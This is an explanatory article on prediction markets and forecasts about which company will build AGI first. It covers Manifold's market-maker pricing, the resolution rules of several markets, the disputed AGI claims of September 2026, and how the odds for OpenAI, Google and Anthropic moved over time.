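# Manifold's prediction markets on which company will achieve AGI first

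## How a multiple-choice market on the AGI race works

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users have written. Several are about which company will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. Each company has a percentage that rises when users bet on the company and falls when they bet against it. Journalists and AI watchers quote these percentages as odds in a race between OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and their rivals.

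The play money is called mana and written Ṁ. New users start with Ṁ1,000 and can buy more, but nobody can convert mana back into cash. According to Manifold's FAQ, traders compete for prestige and a sense of progress. Anyone can create a market. The creator chooses the answers, the closing date and the resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding the winner. The creator also normally resolves the market by declaring which answer has won, and Manifold then pays out the bets. Creators may use their own judgement, and moderators overturn their decisions only in exceptional circumstances. Because people disagree about what counts as AGI, the result can depend heavily on the creator's judgement.

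### The markets and their answers

Manifold has no official market on the AGI race. An article in The Information about bets on AI mentioned two Manifold markets with Google DeepMind as the favourite. OpenAI was ahead in the best documented market on the AGI race in November 2025.

That market is Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, which the user ChrisProsser created and which closes at the end of 2029. It is small. In April 2025 Manifold showed 51 traders and Ṁ3,536 of trading, and seven months later the figures were 60 traders and Ṁ4,670. Traders choose among eight answers:

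- OpenAI/Microsoft
- DeepMind/Google/Alphabet
- Anthropic
- Meta (Facebook) AI Research
- xAI or another AI initiative led by Elon Musk
- Another specific company, outside the five above and their subsidiaries
- A government or coalition of governments
- A university, academic institute, independent researcher or non-profit organisation, or a combination of these

The market has no separate answer for Chinese laboratories. A Chinese company would win under "Another specific company", a laboratory run by the Chinese state under the government answer, and a Chinese university under the last answer. "Another specific company" would also pay out if Amazon, Apple or a start-up that does not exist yet won, so readers cannot infer the chance of a Chinese win from this market. Pairing OpenAI with Microsoft causes a milder version of the same problem, since a bet on OpenAI is also a bet on Microsoft's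 own research.

Other users have asked the question in different ways. Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* drew 43 traders and Ṁ2,123 of trading. Its creator listed Microsoft separately from OpenAI and included Amazon and "A Chinese company" as answers. This market could pay out without anyone building AGI, because the creator would judge subjectively whose accessible models were best. The user eccentricity wrote "Which lab will claim that they have developed AGI first?", which requires only a claim. Accrue's *Eccentricity*, a page on a site that tracks prediction markets, listed it as open in June 2026 with 20 traders and about Ṁ574 of trading. Accrue also listed two versions of "A company from which continent will achieve AGI first?", an open one with 78 traders and a closed one with 35.

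Some related markets are yes/no questions. Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company*, which has 88 traders and closes in 2040, is about whether the first AGI will come from a company that mainly sells access to a model through an API, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* had three traders in May 2026, and its rules don't match its title. It resolves YES if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, so its price doesn't show which country is ahead.

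Creators can also switch off the requirement that the answers add up to 100%. *AI singularity props* has a separate answer for each of several labs announcing AGI before 2027, and more than one could come true. In *What will be true about the first AGI*, "Developed by a Chinese company" is one trait in a long list that traders price independently. Because the percentages in these markets do not divide 100% among competing companies, they are not directly comparable with those in ChrisProsser's market.

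### What a bet does to a price

Traders on Manifold bet by buying shares in an answer. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if that answer wins and nothing if it loses, and a NO share does the reverse. If YES shares in Anthropic cost Ṁ0.12 each, a trader who puts Anthropic's chances at 20% expects to gain Ṁ0.08 per share and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chances at 5% has a reason to buy NO. The price settles when neither side expects enough profit to keep trading, which is why it can be read as a probability. Traders can sell their shares at the current price any time before the market closes, so they don't have to wait for AGI to collect.

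Manifold fills a bet first from limit orders, which are standing offers by other users to trade at a price they have named. The rest goes to an automated market maker, a program that always stands ready to trade. For each answer this program holds a pool of YES shares and NO shares, and the proportion between them sets the price:

price = NO / (YES + NO)

In *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), the user Eliza gives figures for a market with three answers. The pool for the answer at 80% contains 176.8 YES shares and 707.1 NO shares. The pools for the other two answers, both at 10%, each contain 1,060.7 YES and 117.9 NO. YES costs more when traders have bought most of the YES shares in an answer's pool.

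For every Ṁ1 that a trader stakes, the program creates one new YES share and one new NO share, as Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* already described in 2022. It can do so without risk, because exactly one share of the pair will pay Ṁ1 and the stake covers it. If the trader is betting on YES, the new NO shares stay in the pool. The trader gets the new YES shares plus a number of old ones from the pool, and a formula fixes that number. In its documentation for programmers, Manifold gives the formula as y^p × n^(1−p) = constant, where y and n are the YES and NO shares in the pool and p is a weight (not the price). In yes/no markets the weight can vary. In multiple-choice markets, Eliza writes, Manifold has fixed it at one half since it introduced them in 2023, and the rule then comes down to something simpler:

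YES × NO = k

The program's pricing formula uses multiplication so that each share costs a little more than the one before. If the program sold a large order entirely at the opening price, the buyer would get a bulk discount. *Designing prediction markets*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, requires each tiny fraction of a share to cost exactly the current price and writes this as a differential equation, whose solution is a constant product. According to a footnote, other pricing formulas would also have worked.

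From here the cost of moving a price follows in two steps. Combining the price formula with the product rule, the pool of an answer priced at q must hold √k × √(q/(1−q)) NO shares. And since every mana staked on YES leaves one NO share behind in the pool, the stake equals the growth in NO shares. Raising the price from q₀ to q₁ therefore costs

√k × ( √(q₁/(1−q₁)) − √(q₀/(1−q₀)) )

For example, a pool with √k = 100 and an answer at 20% holds 200 YES shares and 50 NO shares, whose product is 10,000. If a trader stakes Ṁ7.74 on YES, the pool's NO shares rise to 57.74, its YES shares fall to 173.2 to keep the product at 10,000, and the price rises to 25%. The trader receives 34.5 YES shares at an average price of Ṁ0.224 each and will collect Ṁ34.5 if the answer wins.

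Moves of the same size can cost very different amounts. In this pool, Ṁ50 raises the answer from 20% to 50%. Lowering it from 20% to 15% takes Ṁ38 of NO bets, about five times the cost of raising it from 20% to 25%, because NO shares in an outsider are expensive and return little profit. Going from 90% to 95% takes Ṁ136. All these amounts are proportional to √k.

Liquidity on Manifold is the mana available to trade against. The creator's fee for opening a market supplies the initial liquidity, and anyone can add more. A trader who had just bet Ṁ50 on xAI in ChrisProsser's market wrote, "This deserves more liquidity." *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes another thinly funded market, where bets of around Ṁ300, then equivalent to $3, made the price spike. However, adding liquidity to a multiple-choice market late is wasteful. When Eliza's example market stands at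 80%, 10% and 10%, an extra Ṁ1,000 adds only Ṁ377 to the value of the pools. The weight cannot adjust to the uneven prices, so the software discards 778 YES shares in the leading answer. Less is wasted when no answer dominates, as has been the case in ChrisProsser's market.

### Keeping the total at 100%

The cost formula applies to each answer separately, so a bet that raised only OpenAI's price would make the eight prices add up to more than 100%. Manifold's software prevents this by placing part of every bet in the other answers' pools.

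The mechanism relies on two equivalences that Manifold sets out in a technical note. One YES share in every answer is worth Ṁ1 in total, since exactly one answer will win. One NO share in an answer is worth the same as one YES share in each of the other answers. When a trader bets on OpenAI, the software buys YES shares from OpenAI's own pool and also buys a NO share in each of the seven other answers. Those seven NO shares are equivalent to seven YES shares in OpenAI and six in each of its rivals. The software can redeem six complete sets for Ṁ6, which leaves one YES share in OpenAI. The seven NO shares cost Ṁ6 plus the price of an OpenAI YES share, so the trader gets that share at its market price, and the purchases lower the seven other prices. The software uses the recovered mana to buy more shares until the trader's stake runs out and the prices again total 100%.

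Because the simple formula leaves all this out, it understates the cost of a move. If all eight pools have √k = 100 and the other seven answers start at equal probabilities, raising one answer from 20% to 25% costs about Ṁ10.3 instead of Ṁ7.7, and the trader gets 46 shares instead of 34.5.

Because the pools are linked, a bet also moves the prices of answers on which the trader has expressed no opinion. One trader in ChrisProsser's market bet Ṁ50 against OpenAI, complaining that Anthropic kept poaching its staff. A NO share in OpenAI is a YES share in every other answer, so the bet raised the prices of Meta, xAI and the government answer as well as Anthropic's.

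Manifold's older markets with many answers divided the pot among the winners, so a late rush of bets could shrink an early bettor's payout. Now the payout is fixed at the moment of purchase. Manifold could instead have used a single pool holding the shares of all the answers. *Designing prediction markets* reports an initial preference for that design but, after problems with it, calls Manifold's linked yes/no pools "superior in every regard".

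### Metaculus, where nobody trades

The forecasting site Metaculus has a similar question without betting, *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which opened on 7 August 2025 and closes at the end of 2075. It had 61 forecasters in an early count and 78 by June 2026, according to a sidebar on Metaculus' page for *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025*.

A forecaster on Metaculus enters a probability for every answer. Metaculus accepts the forecast only if the probabilities add up to 100%, and offers an "Auto-sum" button to help with the arithmetic. Manifold's software does this balancing for its users, whereas a Metaculus forecaster who lowers OpenAI's probability must decide how to distribute those points among the other answers.

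The site then combines the individual forecasts into a community prediction. It takes the median forecast for each answer, giving recent forecasts more weight, and rescales the medians to total 100%. Each user gets one forecast, however strong their views, whereas on Manifold a user with more mana can move the price further.

Metaculus forecasters earn scores instead of winnings. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the correct answer, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who gave the eventual winner 1% receives a heavy penalty. The AGI question also has a "spot scoring time" of 11 August 2025, four days after it opened, and a spot score counts only the forecast that stood at that moment. Metaculus can't calculate any scores until the question resolves, which is scheduled for 1 January 2076 at the latest. On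 Manifold, by contrast, a trader who expects OpenAI's price to jump at its next model release can buy beforehand and sell the same week, regardless of their views on AGI.

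## What counts as AGI and who decides the winner

The payout for traders who hold their shares until the market resolves depends on what counts as AGI. In ChrisProsser's market, AGI means AI that can do almost all human cognitive tasks at least as well as a median professional in each field. The rules exclude physical labour, so the AI doesn't need a body.

### The 95% test

An AI passes the main test if it performs at or above the level of human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. For each job, it is compared with people earning up to the median salary, so it could fall short of the best-paid software developers and still pass. Fixing the year at 2024 keeps the set of jobs the same while AI changes the labour market.

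In ChrisProsser's examples, an AI counts as a software developer only if it can write good code, ask clarifying questions, find its way around large existing codebases, take feedback from a team and estimate how long a task will take. In a field such as computational biology, it must form hypotheses, test them in simulations and write papers that meet the standards of peer review. An AI fails if it consistently makes critical errors that a competent professional would avoid, however good it is at other things. It also fails if users have to phrase their instructions in a special way.

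No existing benchmark covers 95% of remote jobs, and the rules don't specify whether to count occupations or workers. If the count is by workers, a few large occupations such as customer service could decide the result. ChrisProsser accepts that existing benchmarks may not be enough and that the decision may take some judgement.

A widespread consensus among AI researchers that AGI exists overrides the jobs test and can settle the market. ChrisProsser sets no threshold for how many researchers must agree. Disagreement among researchers does not disqualify an AI that passes the test.

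The winner is the first organisation to reveal its AGI publicly, through a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other verifiable evidence. The organisation does not have to put the AI on sale. A company that builds AGI first but keeps it secret can therefore lose to a rival that reveals its own before then.

If several organisations build AGI together, the one that clearly led the research wins, regardless of who paid for it. For example, if Meta bought Anthropic, Anthropic would still win if it led the research, even if it used Meta's money and infrastructure. If no partner clearly led, the one highest on the market's list of answers wins. OpenAI/Microsoft is at the top, so it would win any joint project of its own that had no clear leader. Universities are at the bottom, so Stanford would lose to Google if neither clearly led, but would win if it led the research and Google only funded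 it. The government answer does not cover private companies that do the main work with public money.

### If nobody builds AGI by 2030

If nobody has achieved AGI by 2030, the winner in ChrisProsser's market is whoever has made the most progress towards the criteria. Traders have bet under this clause since at least April 2025.

The clause spares traders an indefinite wait, but it mixes two forecasts in one price. Let q be the chance that somebody builds AGI in time. Let F be a company's chance of being first if that happens, and L its chance of being in the lead if it doesn't. The company's price should then be

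price = q × F + (1 − q) × L

F and L can differ. For instance, a trader might think OpenAI would win a short race but Google's larger income would put it ahead in a long one. That trader would give OpenAI a higher F than L.

OpenAI's price was 29% in November 2025. If q was 40%, two quite different sets of beliefs would both explain that price:

- F = 25% and L = 32%: 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 32% = 29.2%
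- F = 35% and L = 25%: 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 25% = 29.0%

If AGI arrives by the deadline, OpenAI's chance of building it first is one in four under one set of beliefs and more than one in three under the other. The price alone doesn't show which set is closer to what traders think.

The 40% is an assumption, but it is close to one market estimate from the time. In December 2025, Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, which had 11 traders and used a different definition of AGI, had 44% for 2030. When q is 40%, an error of one point in L causes an error of 1.5 points in the estimate of F, because (1 − q)/q = 1.5. When q is 80%, the error in F is only a quarter of a point, so a price of 29% would mean an F of 28% to 30% for any L between 25% and 32%. The price therefore becomes a better guide to who will build AGI first as AGI before 2030 becomes more likely.

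A change in q alone can also move the price, without anyone changing their mind about OpenAI. Suppose traders saw an impressive new model from any company and decided AGI was closer, raising q from 40% to 80%. OpenAI's price would fall to 26.4% if F were 25% and L were 32%, but rise to 33% if F were 35% and L were 25%.

### Announcements and test scores

Some markets depend on what companies say about their AI, not on what it can do. Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money, has one such contract, and the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare reproduces its rules in *When will any company achieve AGI?* The contract pays out if a company officially announces before 2031 that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. The announcement must be explicit, so calling a system "AGI-like", "near-AGI" or even "AGI-level" does not count. A private company qualifies only if at least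 two of the listed business news outlets have covered it, so an unknown start-up can't settle the contract with a press release. Kalshi bars people with material inside information from trading, which matters when a few executives control the timing of the announcement.

Kalshi also has a contract on OpenAI alone. The rule in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* requires only that OpenAI announce by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. The contract would pay out even if Google had made the same announcement a year earlier, so its price of 44% in April 2026 was an upper limit on the chance that OpenAI would be the first to announce AGI before 2030.

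Polymarket, another real-money exchange, has a market with a shorter deadline. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rule, which requires OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" to announce by 31 December 2026 that it has created AGI. Polymarket relies mainly on statements from OpenAI but also accepts a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket, which grades markets on the clarity of their rules, gave this one a C because the rules don't specify which source prevails if they conflict.

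Other markets use a test score. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided cognitive ability into ten equally weighted categories, including reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 58%. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* requires a score above 95%. Each category is worth ten points, so a model with half marks or less in any category cannot pass, even with full marks in the other nine. The developer must also have made the model available to outside customers. Either Hendrycks's team or a third party using comparable methods must announce the score within six months of release.

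Hendrycks's definition covers basic mental abilities and deliberately leaves out specialised job skills. A model could therefore score above 95% and still fail ChrisProsser's jobs test. A company could also win ChrisProsser's market by publicly demonstrating a system it never released, which would not count under the Hendrycks rule.

The odds can depend heavily on the rule. In June 2026, Kalshi's traders put the chance that any company would announce AGI before 2030 at 71%, compared with the 44% estimated six months earlier for a Hendrycks score above 95%. Some of the gap may reflect progress in those six months, but a company can also announce AGI without passing a test.

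The question on Metaculus about who will develop the first AGI has its own resolution criteria. Readers should not borrow them from the site's older question about when the first general AI system will appear. That older question, whose wording Manifold reproduces, can resolve in any of three ways:

- a system demonstrates every ability on a fixed list
- its developers state confidently and credibly that it has those abilities
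- a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote

Even the older question may not match what people mean by AGI. In April 2026, the price in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* implied a 76% chance that the AI that resolves the Metaculus question will not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Seven people had traded in the market by then.

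The newer Metaculus question is about who will "develop" AGI, whereas ChrisProsser's market resolves to whoever reveals it first. A laboratory that kept its AGI secret might be the first to develop it but not the first to reveal it. Because the Metaculus question stays open until 2075, its forecasters also have much less reason to consider what happens if AGI never arrives.

Manifold's "Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?" has rules that don't fit its title. It resolves YES whichever country makes the announcement, and even if the two tie. To match the title, it would need to name one country and resolve YES only if that country came first. The announcement can come from a government, a major research organisation or an established technology company, and it counts even if scientists reject it. The 60% price in May 2026 was therefore the chance that any such body in either country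 would claim AGI by the end of 2030.

### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words quoted in the headline. Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

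*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI. Brockman told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger for OpenAI and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A declaration of AGI once had legal effect under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. A formal declaration would have given the announcement markets a much clearer event to resolve on.

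Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further on 6 September and posted "AGI has arrived." Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Huang had already declared AGI's arrival once that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Within hours of the September post, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

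The research firm Forrester quoted that exchange and agreed with Huang's conclusion. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria the firm published in August 2025, which describe AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester expects AGI to arrive in stages. In the lowest stage, "competent AGI", the software still works within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester considers Astra to have reached that stage, partly because it wrote its own software libraries during a test to solve unfamiliar games.

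These claims don't meet ChrisProsser's rules because there was no widespread consensus among researchers. Forrester itself complained that independent observers kept changing their criteria instead of declaring AGI. The disagreement also predates Astra. Around New Year 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI.

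There was also little evidence that Astra passed the 95% test. OpenAI showed it formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game, and said it could lay out a circuit board and fill out a draft tax return. Those are single tasks, whereas ChrisProsser's examples describe whole jobs, including working with colleagues. Forrester found Astra weakest at collaboration, because it does not adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague would. If ChrisProsser did accept Astra as AGI, the winner would be OpenAI/Microsoft, because OpenAI led the research, while Nvidia supplied the chips.

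Kalshi's any-company contract sets a simpler test, and Brockman came close to meeting it. "Reached" is one of the verbs Kalshi accepts, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, was speaking at the company's own briefing. But Kalshi requires an official company announcement, and Brockman was giving a personal opinion. "Welcome to the AGI era" doesn't help, because it contains no claim that OpenAI has achieved anything. Huang's post doesn't qualify either, because Nvidia was not claiming to have built AGI. On a plain reading of the rules, Kalshi should not pay out on either man's words.

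Polymarket's rule is harder to apply because it accepts an announcement by an official representative. A president briefing the press about a new product is surely an official representative, but it's debatable whether his personal opinion counts as an announcement. News coverage doesn't settle this. Constantin (2026) put the claim in the headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, while Horne stressed that Brockman had not made it on OpenAI's behalf.

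Earlier markets offer little guidance because they ended without a statement comparable to Brockman's remarks about Astra. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* explicitly counted statements from key executives and resolved NO in August 2025. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* also resolved No. Under the GPT-5 market's rule, Brockman's remarks would have made a good case for YES.

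Under the Hendrycks rule, only a score counts, not the claims themselves. Evaluators have until early March 2027 to announce a score for Astra. It would probably be too low, because one of the ten categories is the ability to keep learning new information over the long term, and Forrester says Astra loses what it learns when a session ends. Marcus helped develop this definition, so his dispute with Huang was not due to the lack of one.

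The China/US market has the strongest case for resolving YES, because under its rules a claim from an established technology company counts even if scientists dispute it. A trader could cite statements by Brockman or Huang, and the main counterargument would be that neither made an "official" announcement.

None of these markets or questions is known to have resolved or been formally disputed because of the September claims. Polymarket's contract has the next deadline, 31 December 2026. An approved user will then propose an outcome, and anyone who disagrees with it about whether Brockman's words were an announcement can challenge it through UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputed results.

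## How each company's price has moved on Manifold and Metaculus

OpenAI was the favourite in ChrisProsser's market on Manifold in both April and November 2025, although Google was catching up. On Metaculus, Google's parent company Alphabet led from October 2025 to June 2026, and Anthropic passed OpenAI in the spring of 2026.

The table gives probabilities in percent. Manifold's figures for OpenAI include Microsoft. Each date is the day someone saved a copy of the page.

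| Date | Site | People | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Manifold | 51 | 31 | 20 | 16 | 33 |
| 30 October 2025 | Metaculus | 58 | 23.2 | 32.7 | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| 14 November 2025 | Metaculus | 61 | 21.2 | 34.6 | 18.2 | 26.0 |
| 21 November 2025 | Metaculus | 61 | 21.5 | 35.2 | 17.7 | 25.6 |
| 24 November 2025 | Manifold | 60 | 29 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
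| March 2026 | Metaculus | 72 | 21.5 | 33 | 20.5 | 25 |
| 7 June 2026 | Metaculus | 78 | 21.6 | 33.1 | 26.4 | 18.9 |

Three of these rows come from the leading answers that Metaculus shows next to related questions. The October figures appeared beside Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020). The 21 November figures appeared beside RyanBeck's *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2024), and the June figures appeared beside Metaculus' version of the same question for its AI forecasting tournament.

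The main model releases over the same period were:

- GPT-5 (OpenAI), 7 August 2025
- Gemini 3 (Google), 18 November 2025
- Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026, for selected organisations only
- Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 9 June 2026
- GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 3 September 2026
- Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 28 October 2026, for selected users, and Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November 2026
- Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 9 November 2026

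Only Gemini 3 has prices from just before and just after its release, and only on Metaculus.

### OpenAI's shrinking lead on Manifold

In ChrisProsser's market, OpenAI's lead over Google fell from 11 points in April 2025 to 5 in November. Anthropic fell four points, xAI fell from 12% to 10%, and Meta rose from 1.2% to 6%, a bigger gain than Google's. "Another specific company" stayed at 10%, the government answer at 9%, and the academic answer below 1%.

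GPT-5 and Gemini 3 both came out between those two dates. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, an essay defending the pace of AI development, conceded that GPT-5 had "a botched rollout" and was only an incremental improvement on OpenAI's earlier models. Gemini 3 came out six days before the November copy. These releases are consistent with a small loss for OpenAI and a gain for Google, but the copies are almost eight months apart, so traders could have moved the prices before either model came out.

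The changes came from very little betting. Between the two copies, the market gained nine traders and Ṁ1,134 of trading, or about Ṁ34 a week. One person could have caused Meta's rise. In a pool with √k = 100, raising an answer from 1.2% to 6% costs about Ṁ14 by the simple cost formula, and somewhat more when the linked pools are included.

By the end of 2025, traders had moved Google into first place in the two Manifold markets that Rocket Drew mentioned in an article for The Information. The article almost certainly dates from December 2025, because it describes a late November 2025 forecast by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as recent. It also quotes odds of 11% to 15% that OpenAI would announce AGI "next year", which matches the contracts for 2026.

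Drew did not name the two markets. ChrisProsser's could have been one, since a shift of about three points from OpenAI to Google after 24 November would have made Google the favourite. Eccentricity's "Which lab will claim that they have developed AGI first?" could also have been one, but Accrue lists it without prices. Google was also the favourite in shorter-term markets at the time. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported that Google had a 74% chance on Polymarket of having the best AI model at the end of March 2026.

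Manifold's *AI singularity props* gives separate odds that each of four labs will announce AGI before 2027. Between 10 March and 9 May, OpenAI rose from 12% to 14%, Anthropic and xAI from 11% to 14%, and Google DeepMind from 10% to 12%. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview between those dates, but xAI's odds rose by as much as Anthropic's, so there is no sign that traders singled Anthropic out. The market had 10 traders in March and 11 in May, so differences of a point or two mean little.

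### Alphabet's lead and Anthropic's rise on Metaculus

The Metaculus question opened on the day OpenAI released GPT-5, so it has no earlier forecasts for measuring that model's effect. The launch of Gemini 3 is a better test. Alphabet stood at 34.6% four days before the launch and 35.2% three days after it. Over the same period, OpenAI gained 0.3 points and Anthropic lost 0.5. The later saved page listed news stories from 20 November, which confirms that it dates from after the launch.

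Alphabet gained about half a point immediately after the launch of Gemini 3, though the model may not have caused the gain. Alphabet had gained three times as much in the fortnight before the launch. There were 61 forecasters both before and after it, so the small changes probably came from a few people revising their forecasts. The median doesn't show whether the others had already expected a strong model from Google or simply hadn't returned to the site within three days.

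Anthropic's rise in 2026 was much larger, from 17.7% in November to about 20.5% in March and 26.4% in June, while OpenAI stayed between 21% and 22%. Between March and June, Anthropic gained about six points and the answers outside the top three together lost about six, while the other two leaders hardly changed. Metaculus forecasters thus raised the three leaders' combined share from 75% to 81%.

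Claude Mythos Preview came out during those months. Anthropic restricted access to it because of its hacking ability, which could well have impressed forecasters. But the March and June figures are too far apart in time to isolate its effect, and six people joined the question in between. The release of Claude Fable 5 cannot have contributed, because it came two days after the June copy.

Anthropic's business is another possible explanation, and it doesn't depend on any one model. In January 2026, a FutureSearch forecaster who had been tracking Anthropic's finances predicted that it would become the top lab of the year. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, which the same forecaster published in August, lists Google with Meta and xAI among companies that "can't keep up". Metaculus forecasters still had Alphabet almost seven points ahead of Anthropic in June.

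The June percentages are the latest with a known date. They predate GPT-6 Astra, the Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show how forecasters judged those releases. By 26 October 2026 the number of forecasters had grown to 98, according to Metaculus. The 20 new forecasters are about a fifth of that group, enough to move the medians if they disagree with the earlier ones.

Metaculus forecasters also moved their AGI forecasts earlier during that time. For the site's older question about when the first general AI system will appear, Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* records an estimate of April 2033 from late February 2026. Metaculus showed December 2032 in June and 8 November 2030 in late October. A shorter race should favour the companies already in front, because the rest have less time to catch up, but it doesn't show how Alphabet, Anthropic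 and OpenAI rank against each other.

### Why the two sites disagreed

The best comparison is between Metaculus on 21 November 2025 and Manifold on 24 November, because the dates are three days apart and both fall after Gemini 3's release. Google was 11 points higher on Metaculus than on Manifold, Anthropic was about 6 points higher, and OpenAI was 7.5 points lower.

One possible reason is that ChrisProsser's market settles on the leader at the end of 2029 if there is no AGI, whereas the Metaculus question stays open until 2075. Someone could expect OpenAI to be ahead in 2029 and Google to reach AGI first in the 2030s. *'It's missing something'* (2025), an article published two days after the Metaculus question opened, includes an argument for Google from Rosenberg, a former Google DeepMind employee, who pointed to its advantages in data, hardware and infrastructure and its many products.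 These advantages might matter more the longer the race lasts.

The earlier formula for the Manifold price makes it possible to check how much this could explain. As before, q is the chance of AGI by the deadline, F a company's chance of being first if that happens, and L its chance of being in the lead if it doesn't. Let G be the company's chance of being first if AGI arrives after 2029. Ignoring the possibility that AGI never arrives by 2075, the same beliefs would produce these two figures:

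Manifold = q × F + (1 − q) × L

Metaculus = q × F + (1 − q) × G

The first terms cancel when one figure is subtracted from the other:

Metaculus − Manifold = (1 − q) × (G − L)

For Google, the left side is 11.2 points, so if q is 40%, G must be 18.7 points higher than L. Someone who gave Google a 25% chance of leading at the end of 2029 would therefore have to give it a 44% chance of being first to AGI after that. For OpenAI, G would have to be 12.5 points lower than L.

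A lower q makes the required gap only slightly smaller. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, which had 249 traders and a deadline a year earlier than ChrisProsser's, stood at 29% in April 2026. Even if q were only 30%, G would have to exceed L by 16 points for Google. That is a lot, because the leading company at the end of 2029 would have a head start if AGI came soon afterwards, and the Metaculus estimate in early 2026 was for 2033. Google's data and hardware should also have helped it by 2029. The different deadlines may explain a few points of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

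OpenAI may have led Google on Manifold only because it was paired with Microsoft. Google would have been the favourite if Microsoft's own research accounted for more than 5 of the pair's 29 points. That isn't far-fetched, since Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* listed Microsoft separately and had it at 6% in April 2025. Taking six points from the pair in November would have left OpenAI at 23%, one point behind Google, compared with almost 14 points behind on Metaculus. But in the April prices, OpenAI was well ahead of Google even without Microsoft, at 32% to 17%.

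The longer list of answers on Manifold explains even less. Traders there left about 35% for everyone outside the three leading companies, compared with 26% on Metaculus. Rescaling the three leaders to total 100% removes that difference and leaves both orders unchanged:

| Share among the three leaders | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 24 November 2025 | 45% | 37% | 18% |
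| Metaculus, 21 November 2025 | 29% | 47% | 24% |

Manifold's lower total for the three leaders is at least consistent with another of its markets, on whether AGI will come from a company whose primary product involves selling access to a model through an API. That market's price was 67% in April 2026, and its rules list OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of such companies. The three leaders in ChrisProsser's market totalled 65% in November and 67% the previous April.

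Different ideas of AGI may also have contributed. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison from February 2025, suggested that the two sites disagreed about when AGI would arrive because their resolution criteria differed. ChrisProsser's definition excludes physical work, but according to Longterm Wiki, the older Metaculus question requires an AI that can control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car. Forecasters who applied that requirement to the newer question would favour companies with strong robotics research, such as Google.

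Google may also have lost ground on Manifold because ChrisProsser's market depends on revealing AGI, not just developing it. Traders in *AI singularity props* did consider Google DeepMind the least likely of the four labs to announce AGI, though only by a point or two.

Each forecast came from about 60 people. Google was the favourite in two of Manifold's markets within weeks, so OpenAI's lead here doesn't show that Manifold users in general preferred it. The most likely explanation is that the deadline and the pairing with Microsoft helped OpenAI somewhat, and that thin trading accounts for the rest of the difference.

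### What the prices imply for Chinese laboratories

Neither site gives a figure for a Chinese winner. In ChrisProsser's market in November 2025, the three answers that could cover one stood at 10%, 9% and 0.7%, so traders put the chance below 20%. Their estimate was probably well below that, since those answers also cover many Western organisations.

On Metaculus, Chinese companies had at most a 19% chance in June 2026, the total for every answer except Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI. "Other" made up 10.5 points of that, and two other answers shared the remaining 8.4. If neither of those two is a Chinese company, the maximum falls to 10.5%.

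Some of the 10% on Manifold belongs to new companies founded by well-known researchers, such as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. FutureSearch examined six of them and concluded that three were not on course to reach the frontier of AI until the mid to late 2030s. Traders who agreed could assign more of the 10% to Chinese companies and large American ones. The government answer doesn't indicate which country would be first. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a government project will produce the first AGI at 11%, close to Manifold's 9%, but their question covers governments anywhere.

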